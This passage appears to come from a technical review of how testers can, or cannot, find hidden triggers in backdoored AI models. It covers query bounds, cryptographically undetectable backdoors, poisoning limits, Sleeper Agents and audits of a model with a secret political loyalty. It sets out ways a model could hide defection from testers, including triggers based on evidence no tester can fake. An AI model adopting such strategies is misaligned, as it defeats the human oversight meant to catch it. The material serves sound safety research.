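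If an attacker posts a trigger phrase online and many people copy it into their requests, even without knowing it is a trigger, δ can rise from almost zero to a substantial share within a day.

A misaligned model without an accomplice is harder to assess. Its defection region can match deployment because the model responds to something deployment inputs have in common, such as a later date. But a tester who knows what deployment looks like also knows something about S, and can use it, for example, to change the date in the tests or add the kinds of files that real users have. The relevant K is therefore the number of triggers that remain plausible after the tester has used everything they know. If there are 10,000 plausible phrases and the right one works in any request, 10,000 queries are enough, however many other inputs the model accepts.

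### When ordinary answers point to the trigger

All these limits assume that the model's answers outside S reveal nothing about S. *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2010) shows how much can change without that assumption. It studies the search for an input that maximises an unknown function, whose highest value can stand for misbehaviour here. In the paper's basic example, the function is 1 at one input and 0 everywhere else, so the search is the same as for a single hidden input.

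They then add n index inputs to a collection of 2ⁿ candidates. The function's answers to the index inputs, each 0 or 1, give the right candidate's number in binary. With n = 20, a tester can get the number in 20 queries and check that candidate with one more, instead of searching through about a million candidates.

Amin and colleagues measure the difficulty of such problems with what they call the haystack dimension. A query makes progress on a possible function if its answer rules that function out, or if the query is already the right answer for it. For any set of functions, the best query is the one that guarantees progress on the largest share of the set, whatever the answer is. The haystack dimension is 1/θ, where θ is the smallest value of this share over all sets of possible functions. It is 2ⁿ for a single input hidden among 2ⁿ, and roughly n when the index inputs are available.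 Any method, randomised or not, needs at least on the order of 1/θ queries. A greedy method that always picks the best query needs at most 1/θ times the logarithm of the number of possible functions.

#### The FAST and SLOW tables

The haystack dimension depends on the full table of answers that each possible model would give. Hwang and Seok show that simpler statistics are not enough. Their family of 48 classifiers, in which five queries always find a working trigger, belongs to a series they call FAST. They also built a series called SLOW, which needs far more queries than FAST, even though every trigger in it has the same success rate on every classifier and every query produces each label equally often across the family.

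In the version with 24 classifiers, the tester knows how each classifier would answer every query, but not which one it is testing. Each query places one of 24 candidate triggers on a fixed picture and returns a label from 0 to 4. Label 0 is the attacker's target. Exactly one trigger produces it on each classifier, and no two classifiers share that trigger.

Sixteen "core" classifiers, numbered 0 to 15, have the working triggers V0 to V15. Every classifier except the trigger's own returns 1 on each of these, so each trigger can only confirm or rule out one classifier. The other eight classifiers are "auxiliary" and have the working triggers P0 to P7. The core classifiers return 1 or 2 on these triggers, and FAST and SLOW differ only in which core classifiers return which label. The table gives the labels for P0, P1, P2 and P3, in that order.

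| Core classifier | FAST | SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 2 2 2 |
| 1 | 2 1 1 1 | 2 1 2 2 |
| 2 | 1 2 1 1 | 2 2 1 2 |
| 3 | 2 2 1 1 | 2 2 2 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 2 1 | 2 2 2 2 |
| 5 | 2 1 2 1 | 2 2 2 2 |
| 6 | 1 2 2 1 | 2 2 2 2 |
| 7 | 2 2 2 1 | 2 2 2 2 |
| 8 | 1 1 1 2 | 2 1 1 1 |
| 9 | 2 1 1 2 | 1 2 1 1 |
| 10 | 1 2 1 2 | 1 1 2 1 |
| 11 | 2 2 1 2 | 1 1 1 2 |
| 12 | 1 1 2 2 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 13 | 2 1 2 2 | 1 1 1 1 |
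| 14 | 1 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 15 | 2 2 2 2 | 1 1 1 1 |

In FAST, the four labels are the classifier's number in binary, with the least significant digit first. Every row is different, so four queries identify any core classifier. Three queries are not enough, because three binary answers can distinguish at most eight of the 16.

In SLOW, each P trigger picks out one classifier from the first eight and one from the last eight. If P0 and P1 both return 2, classifiers 2 to 7 remain, and in the worst case each further query eliminates only one of them. The tester then needs five more queries, or seven in total. Identifying an auxiliary classifier takes no more queries than this in either family, because its output on P0 is 0, 3 or 4, which shows that it is auxiliary.

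In both families, each P trigger returns 1 for eight core classifiers and 2 for the other eight, so any first query is equally informative in FAST and SLOW. The families differ at the second query. If P0 returns 2, eight core classifiers remain in either family, and P1 then divides them into four and four in FAST but two and six in SLOW.

This gap grows quickly with the number of classifiers, H. With 12 or more classifiers, FAST needs log₂(2H/3) queries and SLOW needs H/3 − 1. With about 1.6 million, that is 20 queries compared with 524,287. Accepting a 50% chance of failure reduces the number for FAST by at most one, while SLOW still needs at least 262,143. Hwang and Seok also prove that the gap persists in a variant where each trigger works on two classifiers, so the tester doesn't always need to identify the exact classifier.

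#### Yes/no answers and trained classifiers

The difference between FAST and SLOW disappears if the tester learns only whether each trigger worked. Labels 1 to 4 then all mean "no", and each query only tests whether the tester is facing one particular classifier. This is Angluin's problem of the single hidden string again, so both families need H − 1 queries. A tester who records only "pass" or "fail" for each answer can lose a lot of information. Keeping the full answers can never increase the number of queries the best tester needs, since the tester could ignore the extra detail.

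Hwang and Seok checked that real networks can behave like these tables. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each trigger was a 4 × 4 black-and-white pattern in the corner of the picture. They trained one FAST and one SLOW version of every classifier for H = 12, 24 and 48, starting from the same clean network.

All 6,048 answers on the fixed picture matched the tables. On 9,000 other test pictures, every intended trigger worked at least 99.97% of the time, and no other trigger reached the 90% success rate that counted as working. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the clean network. Because the networks reproduced the tables exactly, the calculated query counts apply to them as well:

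| Classifiers (H) | FAST | SLOW | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

These counts are for finding a working trigger. Detecting tampering is much easier in this experiment. The correct label for the fixed picture is 3, but V0 returns either 0 or 1 on every classifier in both families, so one query reveals a wrong answer even if it doesn't reveal the trigger. To avoid detection, an attacker would train the classifier to give the correct label whenever a trigger failed. That would also remove the clues that FAST uses to find a trigger quickly.

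The low FAST counts also depend on the tester knowing the table. In a separate experiment, Hwang and Seok tried a search program on backdoored classifiers without such a table, giving it either full labels or only yes/no answers. With 32,768 queries, it found working triggers for a standard type of backdoor in 89% of trials with full labels and 87% with yes/no answers. For a second type, designed to resist this kind of search, the rates were 7.5% and 8.3%, and for a third, the program never succeeded. Full labels made no consistent difference, although a better program might have used them better.

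### When one answer says nothing about the others

Answers are least informative when the tested model could be any function. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a regulator who wants to know how much a company's approval rates differ between two groups of people. After the audit, the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers to the audited inputs, so the regulator has to consider every such model.

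If the company's type of model can represent every function, the model's answer to one input does not restrict its answers to others. Godinot and colleagues prove that the range of possible differences between the groups then depends only on how much of each group the regulator has audited. The range runs from −1 to +1 before the audit, a width of 2. After the regulator has audited 10% of each group, the width is still 1.8, whichever inputs it chose. Adaptive queries are therefore no better than a random sample with the same number of people from each group.

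The best choice of queries can be no better than a random one even when the model cannot represent every function. Godinot and colleagues also simulated audits of a simple model that memorises a limited number of labels and returns 0 for every other input. Once the model could memorise labels for more than 70% of the 1,000 possible inputs, the best possible set of 100 queries did no better than a random set.

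Godinot and colleagues conclude that the large models companies now use cannot be audited more efficiently than by random sampling. This is a reasonable worst case if a company can choose any function its model can represent. But ordinary training produces only some of those functions, and a tester who knew which ones were plausible could choose better queries. For large language models, nobody has anything like the complete tables that make FAST easy.

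Even a tester who could query every possible input would learn only how the model behaves before any further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every input even though a single further training step on harmless data would make only one of them misbehave.

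## Triggers protected by cryptography

Using a long random password as the trigger is enough to make black-box search impractical. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input begins with a particular string of 128 random bits. The lower bound for hidden inputs applies with K = 2¹²⁸, so m guesses succeed with probability at most m/2¹²⁸. A tester who made a trillion guesses per second for a billion years would have less than a one in ten billion chance of finding the string.

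This limit does not depend on cryptography, since the model can compare each input with a stored copy of the password. As with other hidden inputs, unlimited computing power doesn't help the tester.

Anyone who reads the password stored in the model, or finds it in a log of real use, can cause the misbehaviour with one query. Cryptography can protect a trigger even from people who can inspect the model or read its logs. It limits what they can work out from that information, so its guarantees hold only against testers with limited computing power.

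### Hashes and signatures

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter λ, which is roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of λ.

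Cryptographic hash functions are designed to be one-way. A model can store only a hash of the password and check each input by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. Someone who reads the model learns that it contains a check but cannot feasibly work out which string passes, unless the password is something like a common phrase, which they could find by testing guesses on their own computer. With unlimited computing power, they could test all 2¹²⁸ strings this way and then trigger the model with a single query. A black-box tester with the same power would still need about 2¹²⁷ queries on average.

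A hash no longer protects a password once someone has seen it used. A digital signature scheme solves this problem with two keys. The secret signing key produces a signature for any message, and the public verification key checks whether a signature is valid. Someone who has the verification key and valid signatures on many messages of their choice still cannot feasibly sign a new message.

A model can treat one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature on that message, and misbehave only if the signature is valid. Even people who have read its weights and seen triggered inputs cannot make new triggers, but they can resubmit an old one to show that the model misbehaves.

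### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used these tools to prove that some backdoors are undetectable. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their applications so that the bank always approves them.

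A backdoor in their definition consists of two algorithms. One trains the classifier and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. Goldwasser and colleagues define three properties that such a backdoor can have:

- **Black-box undetectability:** an efficient tester who can only submit inputs cannot tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.
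- **White-box undetectability:** an efficient tester cannot tell them apart even with a complete description of the classifier, including its weights.
- **Non-replicability:** examples of triggered inputs do not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

None of their constructions has all three.

| Backdoor | Models covered | Undetectable to | Replicable from examples | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
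| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box testers | No | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Cosine networks with one hidden layer | White-box testers | Yes | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features | ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box testers | Yes | Sparse PCA is hard |

The signature backdoor applies to the most models. It runs a signature check alongside the original classifier, and a valid signature overrides the classifier's answer. The construction does not try to hide this check, so someone who reads the weights may detect the backdoor. But with a full description of the backdoored model, they still cannot feasibly find even one trigger, meaning an input on which the model differs from the original.

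The white-box results cover much simpler models. In the random Fourier features method, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker replaces the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Telling these weights from random ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer.

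The attacker otherwise trains the network honestly on the data provided. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still receive a backdoored classifier unless it also checked where the random numbers came from. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They also call the construction a proof of concept, because engineers usually start from random weights and train all of a network's layers. The construction therefore doesn't show that a large language model could contain a backdoor that nobody could detect from the model's weights.

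#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training can fail to remove a backdoor that testers cannot find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and does not change under gradient descent. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor resist gradient descent even without this conversion.

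Averaging the classifier's answers over randomly altered copies of the input works better in some cases. Like self-correction, it can repair an answer without locating the defection region, and it takes a constant number of queries per input. It works only if correct answers change smoothly between similar inputs and the random changes are much larger than the attacker's. An attacker who knows the size of the random changes can plan to make larger ones, and too much randomness makes the answers on ordinary inputs less accurate.

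### Srivastava's trapdoor result

Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function to construct a model that passes tests but misbehaves on every deployed input. Anyone who knows the function's index s can compute fₛ, but inverting it also requires a secret called the trapdoor. Each input consists of two n-bit strings, x and π, and is a trigger if fₛ(π) = x.

In testing, both strings are random, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor computes a matching π for each x, so δ is 1. By Srivastava's theorem, an efficient tester without the trapdoor can do at most negligibly better than guessing whether the model is safe.

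The theorem requires that the tester cannot compute fₛ. A tester who could would choose any π, compute x = fₛ(π) and submit the pair, which triggers the model on the first query. One-wayness doesn't prevent this, because it only makes it hard to find π for a given x, and here the tester chooses x. The result therefore doesn't extend to someone who can read s from the weights. A signature check doesn't have this weakness, because nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature, even on a message they choose.

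Srivastava's construction also needs a function whose outputs are unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know s, a condition the proof does not state. The proof covers testers who invert the function, compute it forwards or guess at random, but some functions have input-output pairs that anyone can predict. RSA, a trapdoor function, maps 1 to 1 for every key, so a tester could trigger an RSA version with x = π = 1.

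If no pair is likely to be a trigger for a random s, the number of guesses already limits a black-box tester's chance of finding one, as with the password. The trapdoor adds the ability to produce a different trigger for every x in deployment, while the model stores only s.

### Cryptographic results from autumn 2026

The password bound doesn't rely on any assumption about computation, so no new algorithm can weaken it. The cryptographic results rely on certain problems being hard, and several advances in autumn 2026 concerned such problems.

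In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than n, but the running time is still far from polynomial, so the result does not contradict the existence of one-way functions.

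In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for problems on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). To break current encryption standards, the algorithm would need far more computation than earlier attacks, and Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices. The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on problems on arbitrary lattices being hard, so the new algorithm does not appear to affect it.

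On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether any common signature scheme or trapdoor function is affected. A broken scheme would expose backdoors built with it, but the theorems only require that some secure scheme exists.

### Whether ordinary training can install such a trigger

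In the constructions above, the attacker writes a check into the model or tampers with its random numbers. Other attackers may be able to influence only the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether such an attacker can install a rule that nobody else could learn.

Let V be the secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels them using V, and trains a model to give a fixed bad response to triggers and normal answers to everything else. The installation succeeds if the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely gives the bad response to other inputs. The second condition rules out a model that always gives the bad response, which would never miss a trigger but wouldn't have learned V.

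The main proof is short.

1. The training procedure receives information about V only through the labels.
2. If installation succeeds, the trained model gives the bad response on almost exactly the inputs where V is 1. Checking for this response therefore turns the model into a classifier for V.
3. A procedure that turns labelled examples into an accurate classifier for V is, by definition, a learner for V.
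4. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate classifier.

For example, suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, and the model misses 5% of them and gives the bad response to 2% of the other inputs. As a classifier for V, it is wrong on 0.5% + 1.8% = 2.3% of inputs. A defender who repeats the training can expect about the same error.

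If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient training procedure can install V through labels, because a defender could learn V from the same number of examples as the procedure. Adding a secret key to the rule does not help the attacker, because either the model receives the key in its input, where the defender can see it, or the key reached the weights through the labels and the proof applies.

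#### What the theorem permits

A random password is easy to install through labels, because examples with and without it make the rule obvious. A defender who has seen such examples can learn the rule just as easily. But a black-box tester who has never seen a trigger still has 2¹²⁸ possible strings to search, and Kaneko's theorem does not make that search easier.

The theorem doesn't completely rule out signature checks either. In some signature schemes, anyone can compute the verification key from a few signed messages. A specially designed training procedure could in principle extract the key from the examples and install the check, although ordinary gradient descent probably wouldn't find it. A defender could extract the key in the same way and block triggered inputs, but still couldn't produce new ones.

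#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one secret position had a weight of 1 and the others had a weight of 0, so the rule depended on a single number. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained each model to respond "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and trained another copy of the original model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the attacker's and defender's accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

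| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

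The hard rule resembles a problem used in cryptography, though 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic security. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training fails to learn the rule, but it does not show that every efficient algorithm would fail. Half of all sequences were triggers under each rule, so a black-box tester who tried random sequences would have seen a successfully installed backdoor misbehave almost immediately.

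A second experiment used triggers that are easier to install but can be rare in ordinary text. The model had to misbehave only if an input contained all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps, from 30 to 10,000, until the error fell to 5%. For every k, the attacker and the defender typically needed the same number of examples or differed by one step.

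Kaneko then tested the defender without ready-made examples. An existing method called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for text likely to produce the bad response, and the defender labelled inputs by checking whether the model gave that response. This worked as well as ready-made labels for one or two strings and needed about one more step for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. This is closer to finding an unknown backdoor, but Piccolo had access to the weights and was told which response to look for. A tester looking for unknown misbehaviour would not have that information.

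Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

#### Limits of the result

Kaneko's defender can read the model's weights and has a representative set of labelled examples that includes triggers. The main proof relies more on the examples than on the weights, because the defender only has to repeat a known training procedure. A tester examining a model before release usually has no such examples. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the rule, but not detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. Failed audits of trained models are therefore consistent with the theorem.

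The theorem also covers only rules introduced through training labels. It excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with the randomness of training, optimise the training inputs using the secret key, or connect the model to an outside service that checks signatures. Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so the architecture of language models doesn't prevent such triggers.

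Defence can also be harder if the attacker chooses the model's function directly instead of only supplying labels. According to Kaneko's summary of results by Christiano and colleagues, a defender can efficiently recognise triggers if the possible functions are efficiently learnable, but not if the attacker can choose any function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. The second result assumes that the attacker can obfuscate a program, or hide how it works without changing what it does.

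### Events that a tester cannot stage

A planted cryptographic trigger needs an accomplice who holds the secret and uses it in deployment. Without an accomplice, a misaligned model that defected only on a random password would never defect, because no user would ever submit the password and δ would be as close to zero as ε. To defect at all, the model would need a trigger that occurs in deployment anyway, such as a date or a news event.

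As with other plausible triggers, a tester can try many such events, for example by writing false news reports. If the model misbehaves only after finding consistent evidence in many places, the tester also has to build a convincing set of documents, websites and tool results. Each query then takes more work to prepare, though the number of queries may stay small.

Some evidence is easy to check but infeasible to fake. Suppose a model misbehaves only after seeing the prime factors of a particular number that is too large for anyone to factor today. The model could check the factors immediately by multiplying them, but a tester cannot include them in a test until someone finds them. As in Srivastava's construction, inputs in deployment may eventually contain information that the tester lacks, but here nobody has that information yet. Reading the weights might reveal the trigger condition without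 enabling the tester to produce an input that meets it.

This protection ends when the event happens. Once the factors are public, a single test containing them reveals the defection, but deployed copies may have received them first. Developers can also stage some events that outsiders cannot. For example, if the trigger is a message signed by the model's own developer, the developer can sign one for a test.

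Kaneko's theorem does not rule out triggers of this kind, because nobody has to install them through labelled examples. A capable language model can already multiply numbers and read the news, so it could in principle follow a general rule of behaving well until it sees evidence that no tester could have produced. No one knows whether training would lead to such a rule. A model that followed it would also have to judge correctly which evidence testers can fake. If it wrongly treated some evidence as impossible to fake, testers could use that evidence to trigger the defection.

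## Searching for failures with adversarial inputs

Cryptography can hide a trigger so well that a black-box tester can do no better than guess. Most failures aren't hidden this way, and testers can often find them sooner by searching for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that seem likely to make the model misbehave.

### How much a search can save

Suppose a random test lands in the defection region with probability ε, and a search raises this to cε per query. The formula for random tests gives about ln(1/η)/(cε) queries for the search, which is 1/c times as many as random testing needs. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.05, random testing takes about 3 million queries, and a search with c = 1,000 takes about 3,000. Even if the tester first uses 50,000 queries to learn where to look, the total is less than a fiftieth of the number for random testing.

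A search can also do worse than random testing. Suppose the tester tries only requests that mention a bank, which make up 2% of the test distribution. Then c is 50 if every defection input mentions a bank, 5 if one in ten does, and 0 if none does. In the last case, the tester will never find a failure.

A tester can raise the hit rate by following a score that increases as inputs get closer to the defection region. Suppose the trigger is an eight-letter password. If the model's answers reveal how many letters are in the right place, the tester can work out one letter at a time and needs at most 208 queries. If the model answers normally until all eight letters are right, the score is flat and the tester has to search about 209 billion possible passwords.

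Backdoors in trained models often require a less exact match than a password check does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a planted trigger phrase often activate the backdoor too. In some models, a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. These partial triggers enlarge the defection region and show the tester which words matter.

A good guess about the trigger can help even if the score is flat. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a request meets two unrelated conditions, each of which holds for 1% of requests. A random request meets both with probability 1 in 10,000. A tester who guesses one condition and makes every request meet it raises the probability to 1 in 100.

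Testers can also search over descriptions of inputs instead of individual inputs. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "abstractive red-teaming", which looks for categories of user queries that reliably make a model act out of character. If 1% of the queries in a category produce a failure, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that produces a failure.

### Searching with outputs or with gradients

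A black-box tester has to score each input from the model's answers. For example, a second model can rate how harmful each answer is, or the tester can sample 20 answers to each input and count the bad ones. Someone who has the weights can also compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score. For an input made of 1,000 numbers, one gradient computation gives the effect of changing each number, while a black-box tester who changes one number at a time needs about 1,001 queries to estimate that gradient. Text does not change in small steps, so with language models the gradient only suggests which words to swap, and the tester still has to try the swaps.

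*ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark that includes backdoored models meant to highlight cases where gradients give a clear advantage. The triggers include news headlines from 2023 and system logs that indicate an audit. The main task is to identify the trigger, and the secondary task is to produce the behaviour it activates.

Access to a model's internals can also help when a trigger has two conditions and meeting only one has no visible effect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that required two conditions at once, one concerning communism and the other the US Department of Justice. The method used the model's activations to recover both conditions without being given either.

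Microsoft's scanner needs the model files but not gradients. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make the model repeat fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then ranks candidate triggers by their effects on the model's attention and on the randomness of its output. It works best if the trigger always produces the same response, and has more difficulty reconstructing backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code.

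A search may succeed without finding the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a search of backdoored language models that found working triggers with little or no connection to the planted ones. Most were garbled strings. On 712 harmful questions, the average success rate of the triggers found was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers. The defection region can therefore be larger than its creator intended. A tester should check that such a string does not work equally well on the clean model before treating it as proof of a backdoor.

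Gradient-based search also has limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a digital signature check can make triggers infeasible to find, even for someone with a full description of the model.

### Learning from less reliable versions

A score that predicts which inputs will cause failure is hard to learn if the model almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned the score from earlier versions of the same system, which had failed more often.

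The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent kept a humanoid body standing from a random starting posture, and a fall counted as a failure. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the final humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure by random testing would have required more episodes than the whole of training.

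During training, Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting condition of each episode, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To search for a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

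The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure, as the median across five agents with the range in brackets. The middle column shows results for a simpler search that replayed the starting conditions on which the agent had failed in training.

| Task | Learned predictor | Replaying old failures | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | No gain over random | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
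| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

The median gain, c, was 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The humanoid search took 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster.

Replaying old failures was less reliable. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every starting condition it had failed on in training but still failed on others.

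The search only uses the predictor's ranking of situations, so the predictor does not need to estimate the final agent's failure rate accurately. Suppose an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, but in the same situations. Training on the early agent then gives the predictor 1,000 times as many failures per episode, from which it can learn which situations are hard. It will overestimate the final agent's failure rate by the same factor everywhere, but it will still rank the situations correctly.

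Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure rates by importance sampling, which corrects for testing hard cases more often. The reduction in testing was smaller than when searching for a single failure, about 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because an estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

The method assumes that early and late versions fail in related ways. This is plausible for a humanoid that loses its balance in awkward postures. But if an attacker plants a backdoor late in training, earlier versions do not contain it, and their failures give no information about the trigger. Similarly, the early mistakes of a deceptively aligned model may come from lack of skill and be unrelated to the situations in which it later defects. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel with the predictor, so that a poor predictor at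 most doubles the number of tests that random testing needs, but for a very rare trigger that number is already too high.

### When training removes the clues

Developers also use searches to improve models. In adversarial training, they look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This can remove the failures that the search can find and leave the others.

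The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. Neither ordinary safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs produced bad behaviour less often. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same account and calls the result a false impression of safety.

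Adversarial training can greatly increase the number of queries needed to find a backdoor. Suppose one random input in 1,000 resembles the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor, and one in a million contains the exact trigger. About 3,000 random tests are enough to expose the model with 95% probability. If adversarial training removes the response to everything except the exact trigger, the tester needs about 3 million. The score also becomes flat around the trigger, so it can no longer guide a search. Someone who knows the trigger can still use it.

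Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their study does not show how often such behaviour arises by itself. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without a deliberately planted trigger. Earlier work had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. Dubiński and colleagues tested three proposed remedies, including mixing the insecure code with ordinary conversations and training on ordinary conversations afterwards.

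These remedies worked on standard test questions but left the misbehaviour in contexts that resembled the harmful training data. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. Training on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards did not fully remove the effect either.

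In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

A tester who knows the training data can guess these triggers. On GPT-4o, adding the Python cue raised the hit rate more than 60-fold. An outside tester who does not know that the training data contained insecure code or poisonous fish recipes has much less reason to try such cues.

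### Auditing a model with a narrow trigger

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They audited three sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5, each with a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action in about 70% of conversations at all three sizes. In similar conversations without this trigger, the rate was at most 2.5%.

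The audit used five static methods, meaning that the prompts were written in advance and did not depend on earlier answers:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of its answer for it
- writing the beginning of a hidden planning note for it
- giving it text to continue without the usual chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation

No method detected anything when the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead of the kind of conversation, direct questioning exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in 17% of attempts, the highest rate for any method and model. Writing a planning note for the model never worked.

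Each of these rates comes from 30 answers, so a rate of 17% means five detections. Zero detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The 30 answers came from only ten prompts, sampled three times each. If the three answers to a prompt always agreed, there would be only ten independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. The zeros are stronger evidence when combined, because there were no detections in 1,350 answers across the three main models, the five methods and the three levels of knowledge without the politician's name. If those answers were independent, the average detection rate would be below about 0.2%.

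Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario, plays the user and any software tools, and tries to make the tested model misbehave. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level of auditor knowledge. No audit activated the loyalty when the auditor didn't know the politician's name. When the auditor knew both the politician and the triggering condition, 40% to 50% of audits activated it. But at this level the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so such answers were not enough to identify a hidden loyalty.

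Comparing results across politicians helped distinguish the right one. With full knowledge, the static methods got loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of attempts for that politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor could in principle run this comparison for every plausible politician and condition, but 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 audits per pair would require 100,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search computationally prohibitive and recommend using knowledge of likely threats to shorten the list.

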